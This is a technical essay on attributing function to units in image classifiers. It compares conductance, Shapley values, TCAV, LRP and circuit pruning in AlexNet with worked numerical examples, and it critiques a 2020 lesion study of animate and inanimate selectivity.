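*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) compares several scores with the effect of removing one filter at a time. Its own proposal, conductance, takes account of how the network behaves between an empty image and the real one. The user starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and changes it into the photograph in small steps. At each step, one multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the derivative of the class logit with respect to that unit. The conductance is the sum over all the steps:

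conductance = sum over steps of (derivative of the logit × change in activation)

As with integrated gradients, the scores of all the units in a layer add up to the difference in the logit between the two ends of the path, if the steps are small enough.

Conductance can correct the error in activation times gradient when a ReLU switches off. The earlier unit has a relevance of 30, but zeroing it lowers the logit, ReLU(3a − 24), by only 6. If the unit's activation rises steadily from 0 to 10 along the path, the derivative is 0 until the activation reaches 8 and 3 after that, so the conductance is 3 × 2, or 6.

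The paper measured how the predicted class's logit fell on 100 ImageNet images when single filters were missing, and correlated the falls with each score:

| Score | Correlation with the effect of removal |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

Internal influence averages the derivative along the path but does not account for how much the unit's activation changes. Activation alone was almost useless for predicting which filters mattered, as Dreyer and colleagues later found too. Removing ten or fewer filters changed the predicted label for 97 of the 100 images.

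Activation times gradient beat the more elaborate conductance score, but the paper warns that this test favours the simpler score. Removing one filter while leaving everything else in place is almost the same calculation as activation times gradient. Conductance follows a path on which all the units change together, which matters when some units can compensate for the loss of others.

The two small networks from the discussion of necessity and sufficiency make this clear. Units A and B both have an activation of 1 on a dog photograph, and both are 0 at the baseline. In the first network the logit needs both units, and in the second either is enough:

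| For each of A and B | ReLU(A + B − 1) | 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit if this unit goes | 1 | 0 |
| Conductance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in the logit if both go | 1 | 1 |

Activation times gradient perfectly predicts the effect of removing one unit in both networks. But it gives the redundant pair in the second network a score of 0, so a search based on it would miss both units. Conductance gives each of them 0.5, but it doesn't distinguish between the two networks, so you can't tell from a high score whether the unit is necessary by itself. It also takes more computation, because each step along the path needs its own gradient. With 50 steps, each image needs 50 gradient calculations instead of one, and the paper reports that its own implementation didn't scale well.

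### Neuron Shapley

The Shapley value in the table comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among its members. Neuron Shapley applies it to the units of a network. All the units in a layer are silenced, then restored one by one in a random order. A unit's Shapley value is how much performance improves when that unit is restored, averaged over all possible orders.

In the second small network, whichever unit returns first raises the logit from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. In the first network, the unit that returns second gets the credit, so each unit again gets 0.5.

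The Shapley value is based on actually removing units, so it doesn't depend on a gradient being accurate over a large change. The user can also choose the measure of performance. If the measure is accuracy on dogs, the values divide that accuracy among the units, and repeating the calculation for cats would show whether the same units contribute to both. Using accuracy over all classes would mostly give high values to units with broad effects.

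The Shapley value takes far more computation than the other scores. A layer with 256 channels has 2²⁵⁶ possible groups, so the user has to sample some of the orders. Each order takes 256 tests of the network, so 1,000 orders take 256,000 tests, each on a whole set of images. Activation times gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass per image. A sensible compromise is to use that score to narrow the layer down to a few dozen candidates and calculate Shapley values for those. This first step may drop redundant units like A and B, so the candidates should also include some that conductance ranks highly.

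### Critical pathways

An alternative to scoring units one at a time is to look for a critical pathway, the smallest part of the network that gives the same answer for an image. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) treats this search as a constrained optimisation problem and solves it by removing the units that contribute least to the prediction for that image. The gradient of the pruned network showed the important pixels better than the gradient of the full network did.

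A pathway that gives the right answer isn't always the one the original network used. Let the logit be E + C, where C = ReLU(1 − D), and let D and E both have an activation of 1 on some photograph. Then C is 0, and the whole logit of 1 comes from E. Removing D and E raises C to 1, so the logit is still 1. A search that looks only for a small network with the same output could therefore return C, which was inactive on the photograph. Removing units with low contributions is safer because C contributes 0 and E contributes 1, so C would be removed before E.

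Each pathway is also specific to one photograph rather than to the class. The classifier may recognise one dog by its ears and another by its coat, so the pathways for 100 dog photographs could differ a lot. Units that appear in most of these pathways would be reasonable candidates for a functionally selective group, if they appear less often in the pathways for cats and cars.

### A circuit for each AlexNet class

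In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extracted a separate circuit of connections, rather than units, for each of AlexNet's 1,000 classes. They scored each connection by multiplying the signal it carries by the derivative of the class logit with respect to that signal, then averaging over images. Without rescaling, the scores of all the connections leaving a unit add up to the unit's activation times its gradient, so this scoring method is closely related to the basic LRP rule. As few as four images per class gave a stable ranking.

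They removed the lowest-scoring connections first, beginning with the fully connected layers and then moving to the convolutional ones. To test a circuit for zebras, they let the circuit calculate the zebra logit and took the other 999 logits from the intact network. They measured

circuit substitution accuracy = share of zebra images labelled "zebra" − share of other images labelled "zebra"

Removing connections can shift the zebra logit up or down on every image, so they also adjusted the logit's bias to get the best result. They stopped pruning when accuracy on 20 images per class fell below a threshold, then tested the circuit on 30 new images per class.

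On average, 45.3% of the connections could be removed, and the remaining circuits reached an accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network. The share removed varied widely between classes, with a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points. These figures come from testing each class separately against all the others, unlike the pruning results for three classes.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) reports much smaller circuits. The median class needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's accuracy. Accuracy often rose at first as connections were removed, and the median class peaked at 188% of the full network's accuracy with 13.3% of the connections left. A stricter accuracy target probably explains only part of the difference between this 5% and the roughly 55% that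 remained in the other experiment, so neither figure is a safe estimate of how much of AlexNet a class needs.

Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes the interference. Another possible explanation is that the scores keep their sign, so pruning first removes the connections that lower the zebra logit. The logit would then rise on all images, and the network would recognise more zebras but also label more horses as zebras. Subtracting the false alarms, as Andrade and Konkle did, guards against this, but Andrade and colleagues don't mention doing so. Another way to check would be to start by removing the connections with scores closest to zero, which worked better for Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues.

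The circuits also overlap. Andrade and Konkle measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one. Some pairs of classes had clearly separate circuits, but most pairs had very similar ones. Some similarity is expected by chance, because two random circuits that each keep 55% of the connections would score about 0.38. In the experiment with smaller circuits, where chance overlap should be low, the shared portion still ranged from under 1% to over 99%.

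Even circuits that share few connections may not work independently, so separate sets of weights are weak evidence of separate functions. *Sparse but Not Simpler* reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

Every test of the AlexNet circuits measured sufficiency by keeping the circuit and removing everything else. Nobody removed a circuit to see which classes would fail. *Granular Concept Circuits* removed its groups of units from transformers and found that accuracy fell much more than when random units were removed. The corresponding experiment on AlexNet would remove the connections that belong to the zebra circuit and few other circuits, and measure accuracy on all 1,000 classes. If accuracy fell far more for zebras than for horses and tigers, the high-scoring connections would be functionally selective as well as sufficient.

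## Why can a selective function escape both methods?

TCAV and LRP can both miss a unit that the classifier needs, because both multiply a number for the unit by the same gradient, usually on images of one class. As explained earlier, the two scores are

TCAV share = vⱼ × gⱼ

relevance under the basic rule = aⱼ × gⱼ

A unit's TCAV score is zero if its CAV entry vⱼ is zero, and its LRP score is zero if its activation aⱼ is zero. Both scores are zero if the derivative gⱼ is zero.

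### Four units with a linear readout

Suppose that a class logit is a weighted sum of four units, as it would be in the last layer before the output. The CAV is the difference between the mean activations on class images and on other images, without rescaling:

| Unit | Mean on class images | Mean on other images | Weight | TCAV share | Relevance on class images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
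| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Unit 2 is the most selective, but the logit doesn't depend on it, and both methods correctly give it zero. They disagree about units 3 and 4. Removing each unit in turn shows why:

| Unit removed | Mean logit on class images | Mean logit on other images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
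| 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

With a linear readout, relevance and the TCAV share each exactly predict a different effect of ablating a unit. Relevance equals the logit lost on class images, and the TCAV share equals the reduction in the logit gap between class images and other images.

Suppose that every image has these mean activations and that the highest rival logit is always 2.5. Without unit 3, the network fails to recognise class images, because their class logit is only 2. Without unit 4, it still recognises every class image, but it also assigns other images to the class, because their class logit rises to 3.5. Unit 4 therefore prevents false alarms, but an experimenter who measured accuracy only on class images would conclude that the unit is unnecessary, and LRP on those images would seem to confirm this.

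The harm from removing unit 3 depends on the assumption that it doesn't also raise the rival logits.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies cases like unit 4, which it calls encoded absences. A network might recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture doesn't show a spaniel's snout. Pictures of setters rarely contain that snout, so explaining the setter logit on setter pictures can't show the snout's role. The paper therefore also explains the setter logit on pictures of other classes, where the snout should get a negative score. In the example, unit 4 has a relevance of −2 on other images. Subtracting each unit's relevance on other images from its relevance on class images gives 1.5, 0, 0 and 2, which are the TCAV shares.

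LRP's result is therefore correct for the class images, but the user also needs to run LRP on other images. The extra computation grows with the number of classes.

To test whether trained networks contain such suppression, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with the kind of patch that activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Features of one class often suppressed channels that were important for a similar class. The experiment is good evidence that suppression is common, but it measured activations, so it doesn't show how many false alarms suppression prevents.

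Their experiment on skin pictures is closer to a test of function. They trained networks on pictures where every benign case had a colourful patch and no malignant case did, and penalised the networks for using the patch as evidence for "benign". The networks were then 88% accurate on malignant pictures without a patch, but only 17% accurate when the researchers added one. The networks had apparently learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. When the researchers also penalised the patch's effect on the malignant logit, accuracy on malignant pictures with an added patch rose to 43%. This is still far below 88%, so these networks probably relied on the patch's absence to some extent.

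### Units that cover for each other

Redundant units can escape both methods and single-unit ablation too. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with the formula

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

which also describes the second small network in the discussion of necessity and sufficiency. On a dog photograph, both activations a and b are 1, and so is the dog logit y. Both gradients are zero, so both relevances are zero, as shown earlier, and both TCAV shares are zero whatever the CAV. The basic rule assigns the whole logit to the constant 1.

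Removing either unit alone leaves y at 1. Removing both lowers it to 0.

The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but finding the units that the network depends on requires knowing the effect of large ones, so both methods fail here. The units may still show up in less clear photographs. If the dog is half hidden and both activations are 0.4, then y is 0.8 and each unit has a relevance of 0.4. Including difficult images can therefore help when averaging relevance over a class.

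On the clear photograph, integrated gradients gives each unit 0.5, as conductance did. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT compares activations with their values on a reference input. When both units are zero on that input, DeepLIFT also gives each unit 0.5, and it takes only one backward pass.

A similar correction exists for whole concepts. Schrouff and colleagues combine TCAV with integrated gradients in a score called integrated conceptual sensitivity. One version compares the network's output before and after a step of length λ backwards along the CAV:

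score = output(a) − output(a − λv)

Here a is the whole list of activations. If the CAV is (0.71, 0.71) and λ is 1.41, the step takes both redundant units to zero and the score is 1, whereas the ordinary sensitivity is 0. The step removes the two units together, and the CAV determines which two. The correction also reduces false positives. In a network that classified bars by orientation, ordinary TCAV found colour significant in two of three layers, although colour was irrelevant to the task. The integrated score, with a black image as the starting point, did not.

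Another check that takes little computation is to remove one unit and recalculate the relevance of the others. If both activations are 0.9, both relevances start at zero. Removing the first unit changes the ReLU's input to 0.1 and raises the second unit's relevance to 0.9. An increase like this identifies a unit that was redundant with the one removed.

Joint ablation is the most direct test, but there are too many groups of units to try them all. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) samples groups from the whole network, so redundant units can be in different layers. It estimates Shapley values for 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and stops testing a filter once it is clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network, this method needed about a tenth as many samples as ordinary sampling.

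Ghorbani and Zou ranked the filters in Inception-v3 by their contribution to its overall accuracy, so the highest-ranked filters may not be selective for any one class. Removing the top ten lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. The ranking clearly identifies filters that the network depends on, but the drop doesn't show how much redundancy there was, because ten filters that each matter separately could cause the same drop.

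### Effects that cancel inside the network

A unit can also matter because it keeps a later unit inactive. In this case single-unit ablation works and integrated gradients can fail. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, give the example of a unit that computes

ReLU(0.9 × x₁ − x₂)

If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the sum is −0.1 and the output is 0. Both gradients are zero, even though setting x₂ to zero would raise the output to 0.9. On a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum is never positive, so integrated gradients also assigns zero to both inputs.

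Suppose x₁ responds to fur, x₂ responds to collars, and the later unit responds to wolves. Let the dog logit be 2 minus the wolf unit's activation. On a photograph of a dog with a collar, the dog logit is 2. Removing the collar unit lowers it to 1.1, so if the wolf logit is 1.5, the network classifies the photograph as a wolf. The correct classification depends on the collar unit, but TCAV, LRP and integrated gradients all give that unit a value of zero on this photograph.

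Shapley values handle this case because they include the situation where fur is present and the collar unit is missing. They give 0.45 to the collar unit and −0.45 to the fur unit. Dejl and colleagues also propose an attribution method that keeps positive and negative influences separate so that they can't hide each other. They report that an average of 49% of units in fully connected networks were involved in conflicts that gradient-based scores miss. Their attribution experiments used tabular data, so the figure for image classifiers could be quite different.

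Two units that are both necessary can cause a similar problem. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss the smaller of two activations, which a network can compute as

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

If a is 2 and b is 1, the result is 1, and removing either unit lowers it to 0. Raising a slightly has no effect, because it increases both terms equally. The first unit therefore gets a relevance of 0, and the second gets all the relevance. Integrated gradients gives the same wrong result if both activations rise together from zero. Ablating the units one at a time finds both. A search that uses integrated gradients for redundant units and single-unit ablation for conflicts will miss less than either method alone.

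### Functions spread over many units or layers

If many units share a function, each one's score can be correct but too small to notice. Suppose 100 units activate at 1 on dogs and 0 on other images, and each has a weight of 0.1 in the dog logit. Together they add 10 to the logit on a dog image. Each unit has a relevance of 0.1 and, with the unscaled CAV, a TCAV share of 0.1. LRP would rank a single grass unit with a relevance of 1 above each of them.

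Both scores are correct, because removing one of the 100 units lowers the logit by only 0.1. Searching for a single dog unit is a mistake because the function belongs to a group. TCAV's total sensitivity of 10 shows the group's effect before the score is divided among the units. When the total is large but no unit has a large share, there is good reason to test a direction instead of individual units.

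The relevant subspaces described earlier are the corresponding remedy for LRP. Chormai and colleagues calculate them by adding a virtual layer that rotates the activations and then rotates them back, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The same construction allows ablation of one direction u, by replacing the activations a with

a − (u · a)u

In the example, u has 100 entries of 0.1, and u · a is 10. Every activation falls by 10 × 0.1, from 1 to 0, and the dog logit loses its 10 points. In a real network, the direction may also carry information about other classes, so the experimenter still has to measure the damage to those classes.

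A function spread over several layers can escape even when it involves few units. In a ResNet, a shortcut can carry an early unit's signal past a later layer. If y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), with a in the early layer and b in the later one, removing the important units of one layer at a time will reveal neither. Ghorbani and Zou similarly object that methods treating one layer's units as the network's inputs leave out interactions with units in other layers.

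AlexNet has no shortcuts, but units in different layers may still form a chain, each feeding the next. This may be one reason for the disagreements between layers that *Explaining Explainability* reports. Joint ablation helps distinguish a chain from parallel routes. In a simple chain, removing the early units already silences the later ones, so removing the later units as well does little extra harm. If the routes are parallel and each can support recognition alone, removing both does much more harm than the two separate removals combined.

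### Concepts with a curved boundary

TCAV represents a concept by one direction, which doesn't work if the concept occupies separate regions of the activation space. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain this with four animals. A layer may let the network separate each animal from the others with a straight boundary, although no straight boundary separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Two units are enough for an example:

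| Animal | Striped? | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Zebra | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Lion | No | 2 | 0 |
| Cow | No | 0 | 2 |

Each unit has a mean activation of 1 on both the striped and the plain animals, so the pattern-based CAV for "striped" and the TCAV shares are zero. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four animals right. But without unit A, tigers have the same activations as cows, and lions have the same activations as zebras.

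LRP doesn't need the concept. If the tiger logit is A + B − 3, units A and B each have a relevance of 2 on tigers. This shows that both units matter for tigers but doesn't connect them with stripes.

TCAV may have missed a concept if a nonlinear classifier detects it well but a linear one detects it badly. Whether this is a failure depends on what the network does next. If later layers combine A and B to detect stripes, TCAV has missed a concept that the network uses. If the next layer is the output, the network never computes "striped" as a separate step, and a user looking for the tiger units should have tested the concept "tiger" instead.

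Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the CAV with a concept activation region, whose boundary can be curved. Their score for a class, called TCAR, is the share of its images that fall inside the region. They compared this score with the true share of each class's images that showed the concept:

| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
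| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The comparison favours TCAR because both TCAR and the reference measure how often the concept is present, whereas TCAV is meant to measure the concept's influence on the output. TCAR improves TCAV's probe by allowing a curved boundary, but it doesn't use the output gradient, so it can't measure that influence. A high TCAR score means that the layer encodes stripes in most tiger photographs, but the network might still ignore them.

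Another method keeps the gradient. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, train a second network to predict the concept, starting from the weights of the first. For each image, they use the slope of the concept prediction in place of a fixed CAV. If cⱼ is the derivative of the concept prediction with respect to unit j, the unit's share is

cⱼ × gⱼ ÷ (c₁² + c₂² + …)

In the example, the function (A − 1) × (B − 1) equals 1 for striped animals and −1 for plain ones. On tigers, its derivative with respect to each unit is 1. The tiger logit's derivative with respect to each unit is also 1, so each unit gets a share of 1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. The method finds both units, although their entries in the ordinary CAV are zero.

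Bai and colleagues first tested the method on a function whose true derivatives they knew. The method's mean squared error was 0.0036, compared with 0.0347 for the best CAV. They then used each method to rank 112 bird attributes by importance for each photograph. The new method placed about 98% of the bird's labelled attributes in the top 30 in all three networks tested, while TCAV placed between 61% and 73% there.

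The test on birds has the same weakness as the TCAR comparison, because a bird can have yellow wings without the network using them. The second network may also learn to predict a concept from information that the classifier ignores. Because of this risk, Bai and colleagues recommend using the latest layer that still allows accurate prediction of the concept. Removing the highest-scoring units would be a stronger test.

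### Averages that hide opposite effects

A concept or unit can strongly affect the classification of every photograph and still have an average effect of zero. Suppose a dog breed includes black dogs and white dogs, and a dark background makes the white ones easier to recognise and the black ones harder. If the sensitivity to "dark background" is 2 on the half of the photographs that show white dogs and −2 on the half that show black dogs, the TCAV score is 0.5, which Kim and colleagues' test treats as no effect. A unit's relevance can average to zero in the same way.

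Ablation doesn't automatically solve this problem. If removing a unit raises accuracy on a breed's black dogs by 20 points and lowers it on the white dogs by 20, overall accuracy on the breed stays the same when there are equal numbers of each.

The scores for individual photographs are correct, but averaging them discards the information the user needs. A histogram of the scores would show two separate groups. The user can fix this by calculating the scores and the damage separately for each group, keeping the sign. Repeated runs help with an unstable CAV but not with this problem, because the effects would cancel in every run.

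### Categories without a logit

TCAV and LRP both start from a model output, but a super-category such as "animate" may not have one. A user can train a CAV for "animate" from example pictures, but TCAV still needs a class logit to differentiate. If the user chooses the beagle logit, TCAV measures how sensitive the beagle score is to the "animate" concept.

Take a network with four outputs: dog, cat, car and cup. Unit A adds 1 to the dog and cat logits. Unit B adds 2 to the dog logit and subtracts 2 from the cat logit. Nothing else affects the logits, and both units have an activation of 1 on a dog photograph. Their relevance depends on the output from which LRP starts:

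| Starting output | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 1 | 2 |
| Cat logit | 1 | −2 |
| Mean animal logit minus mean object logit | 1 | 0 |
| Log odds of an animal answer | 1 | 1.93 |

When we start from the dog logit, unit B looks twice as important as unit A, and nothing indicates that unit A helps to recognise animals in general. Subtracting the mean object logit from the mean animal logit gives a quantity that distinguishes the two units. Its gradient is the mean gradient of the animal logits minus the mean gradient of the object logits, so TCAV can use it too.

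The log odds in the last row are

log(total probability of the animal classes ÷ total probability of the object classes)

This output gives most weight to the animals with the highest predicted probabilities. On the dog photograph, "dog" has 98% of the probability assigned to animals, so unit B scores 2 × 0.98 − 2 × 0.02, or about 1.93. The score is high because removing unit B lowers the dog logit and makes an animal answer less likely. The difference of means is therefore better for finding units that support animal classes in general, while the log odds are better for finding units that keep the answer within the super-category on a particular photograph.

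If a user has scored only single classes, a missed super-category is not evidence that either method failed, because the user never tested for it. The ablation test also has to match the constructed output. If the network labels a dog as a cat after losing unit B, its ordinary accuracy falls, but it has still recognised an animal. To test for units that support "animate", one would count any animal label as correct for pictures of animals, and separately check how often the network labels an inanimate object as an animal.

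## Did selective functions in AlexNet escape TCAV, and how could that be tested?

In *Using pre-trained neural networks to validate the impact of distinct clusters* (2020), Suresh and Carter found groups of AlexNet units whose removal mainly harmed recognition of one super-category. They concluded that techniques like TCAV cannot identify some functional selectivity in the network. But their text reports no TCAV or LRP scores for those units, so it doesn't show that either method would have missed them. The claim is more plausible for TCAV than for LRP, and a fairly simple experiment could test it for both.

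### The 2020 lesion study

Suresh and Carter wanted to know how a network arranges its functions. They were motivated partly by brain research, where nobody can remove a chosen group of neurons from a person to see what it does. They treated TCAV and LRP as existing measures of functional importance and hoped to extend such measures to a whole network and to super-categories. Their two super-categories were animate and inanimate things, and AlexNet has no output for either.

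They counted 658,272 units. This is the number in the seven hidden layers of the original AlexNet if each position in a channel counts as a separate unit:

| Layer | Units | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 290,400 | 44.1% |
| conv2 | 186,624 | 28.4% |
| conv3 | 64,896 | 9.9% |
| conv4 | 64,896 | 9.9% |
| conv5 | 43,264 | 6.6% |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 0.6% |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 0.6% |

They grouped the units by similar activation in two stages. The first used k-means, an algorithm that gathers items around a chosen number of centres, to reduce the units to 65,827 summary points, each standing for about ten units. This probably saved a lot of computation, because it cut the number of pairs from about 217 billion to 2.2 billion.

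In the second stage, they clustered the summary points with several algorithms. Mixture models treat the data as a blend of overlapping groups. Ward clustering repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. HDBSCAN finds dense regions and can leave stray points unassigned.

These algorithms can divide the same points into few clusters or many. Suresh and Carter chose the number of clusters, k, using four-fold cross-validation, which splits the training images into four parts and tests on each part in turn. They looked for the k that produced a cluster whose removal had the largest impact on only one of the two super-categories.

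Removing such clusters lowered sensitivity for the targeted super-category by 0.6 to 0.8. Sensitivity is the share of a category's images that the network recognises, so a drop of 0.7 could be from 0.9 to 0.2. Suresh and Carter say the damage was specific to the target, but they give no figure in the text for the other super-category.

Clustered units in the middle layers had more impact on classifying animate images, but no layer had a distinctive effect for inanimate images. Suresh and Carter conclude from the second result that techniques like TCAV can't identify some functional selectivity, and that it is possible to isolate the units behind a function spread across the network. They call both conclusions surprising.

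### From spread-out damage to a limit on TCAV

The argument against TCAV seems to be that the units for inanimate objects lie in many layers, while TCAV examines one layer at a time. Suresh and Carter don't say explicitly that TCAV has this limit, but it does, since a CAV covers only the units of its own layer.

Running TCAV in all seven layers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the scores of units in different layers aren't comparable. Each CAV is rescaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. If all the entries in a layer were the same size, each would be 1/√290,400, or 0.0019, in conv1 and 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in fc7. Units in fc7 would then have an advantage of about eight to one that is unrelated to their function. Leaving out the rescaling removes this particular distortion.

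Researchers have also tried to link CAVs across layers. *Granular Concept Circuits* describes one such method, VCC, and argues that VCC's concepts don't line up with the structure of the network, which makes it difficult to locate where a concept emerges. The paper proposes a rival method, but its criticism is consistent with the general difficulty of tracing a direction back to units.

A method that examines one layer at a time can still find a function that spans several. Like TCAV, the localizer that Prince and colleagues used ran separately in every layer. They then silenced the units it had found in all layers at once. A TCAV user could likewise silence the highest-scoring units of every layer at once.

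AlexNet's structure also makes it hard for TCAV to miss a function at every layer. The network has no skip connections, so whatever distinguishes a teapot from a terrier at the output must pass through fc7. With a pattern-based CAV, as in the earlier example of four units, any fc7 unit that helps separate the mean logits has a nonzero TCAV share. A unit with a share of zero could still affect accuracy in other ways, such as by cancelling noise.

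It is also unclear what the lack of a layer-specific effect means, because Suresh and Carter don't report the drop in sensitivity for each layer in their text. Suppose that removing the whole inanimate cluster lowers sensitivity by 0.7. If removing only its units in any single layer, such as conv3, also lowers sensitivity by 0.7, then the units form a chain, and TCAV would have seven chances to find part of it, one in each layer. But if removing the units in any single layer lowers sensitivity by only 0.02, the remaining units in that layer can apparently compensate, and the function would be harder to find.

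None of this is evidence against LRP, which scores the units of every layer in a single backward pass. Suresh and Carter mention LRP in their motivation but not in their conclusion. If LRP misses selective units here, the cause must be something other than the number of layers, such as redundant units with a gradient of zero.

### How selective were the lesions?

The claim also requires that the clusters were selective. Choosing k to maximise the difference between the two super-categories makes the chosen clusters look more selective than they are, unless the final figures come from other images. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call using the same data for selection and measurement "double dipping". The MRC CBU, a brain research unit, illustrates the error with a simulation that selects a brain region because it responds more to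 condition A than to condition D, and then compares A with a third condition, B. The true difference between A and B is zero, but it appears significant (p < 0.01) in the data used for the selection. The distortion disappears in independent data.

Picking the clusters with the largest measured differences probably doesn't by itself explain drops as large as 0.6 to 0.8. Suppose a researcher removes 200 clusters one at a time, each removal harms both super-categories equally, and noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of the 200 differences will be about 0.14 on average. Noise could turn a selective drop of 0.5 into one of 0.6, but it is unlikely to produce the whole effect unless there were very few test images.

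A more serious gap is that Suresh and Carter's text doesn't describe a control lesion, removing the same number of units at random. One of the clusters might contain tens of thousands of units, and removing that many at random could do a lot of damage. It could also affect animals more than other classes. About 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are animals, and more than 100 of these are dog breeds, which are easy to confuse. If an image counts as recognised only when the network names the exact class, almost any lesion could reduce recognition of animals more than of other things.

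Counting any animal label as correct creates a different problem, because a lesion that destroys recognition altogether can look perfectly selective. If the lesioned network labels every image "teapot", sensitivity for animate things falls to zero and sensitivity for inanimate things rises to 1. To rule this out, one has to check that the network still distinguishes teapots from fire engines.

Finding one cluster for each super-category doesn't fix these problems. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation, where one lesion harms A and spares B, and another does the opposite. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* warns that single-lesion experiments can give a biased picture even when they produce a double dissociation, and that lesion studies need consistent cross-validation and controls.

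*Commentary on Thomas* gives the example of a network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to map written words to their meanings. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, so they made better use of the network's recurrent connections and depended less on its feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, although people would usually infer from such results that each kind had a separate module. Researchers have inferred separate modules for living things and artefacts in the same way, from patients who have trouble with only one of the two.

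Plaut's result is less of a problem for the claim that AlexNet has functionally selective groups of units. A group is selective if disabling it harms classification of one category much more than the other, even if the group isn't a separate module. But the result is a reason not to call the clusters AlexNet's "animate system" and "inanimate system".

A later study used a different network. Suresh (2021), in *How are animate and inanimate categories differentiated*, clustered the units of MobileNetV2 by their activations on animate and inanimate images and removed one cluster at a time:

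| Group removed | Deficit for inanimate images | Deficit for animate images |
|---|---|---|
| Inanimate-selective units | 79.49% | 25.64% |
| Animate-selective units | −5.13% | 71.8% |

The inanimate-selective units had similar activation profiles, while the animate-selective ones did not. Suresh therefore sees evidence of functional selectivity for inanimate objects but not for animate ones. In AlexNet, the animate category had the clearer location, in the middle layers. These findings don't contradict each other, since one is about similar activations and the other is about layers, but they suggest that neither asymmetry holds for image classifiers in general.

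All four percentages are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that each comes from 39 images or a multiple of 39. With 39 images, the 5.13% improvement for inanimate images would be two images. We would also expect an improvement if the lesion made the network slightly more likely to answer with an object. The abstract doesn't mention TCAV, LRP or a random lesion, so it neither strengthens nor weakens the 2020 claim.

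### Animate and inanimate routes

Work on AlexNet's connections has since produced better evidence that an LRP-like score can reveal super-categories. Prince and colleagues suggested that training creates partly separate routes through a network, along which units with different preferences pass on different kinds of image content. Looking for such routes requires a score that can follow a function from layer to layer.

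Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tested a suitable score on kernels. A kernel is the part of a filter that is applied to one channel of the previous layer, so it connects that channel to the filter's output channel. They multiplied the kernel's output at each position by the derivative of a chosen later channel's activation with respect to that output, took the absolute value, and averaged over positions. Apart from the absolute value, this is the basic LRP rule's calculation with a channel in place of a class logit.

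The researchers kept only the highest-scoring kernels and measured how well the chosen channel's activations on 2,000 images correlated with the originals. In AlexNet and three other networks, choosing kernels by this score worked better than choosing them by the size of their weights. One channel in AlexNet's conv3 had 12,864 kernels leading to it, and 13 of them reproduced its activations closely. The score can therefore be used to trace a function back through several layers, at least for some channels.

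Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) extended this approach to all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*. They scored AlexNet's connections using activations and gradients, but pruned positive and negative connections separately to preserve the balance between excitation and inhibition. They used a second measure to set how much to prune from each layer. The resulting circuits used 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than all of it.

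That small gain helps interpret the earlier circuits, the best of which reached 188% of the full network's accuracy. If most of the accuracy above 100% came from removing inhibitory connections first, a balanced method should lose most of it, and the 2026 circuits fit this explanation. But the way pruning was divided between layers also changed, and the two figures come from different stages of pruning.

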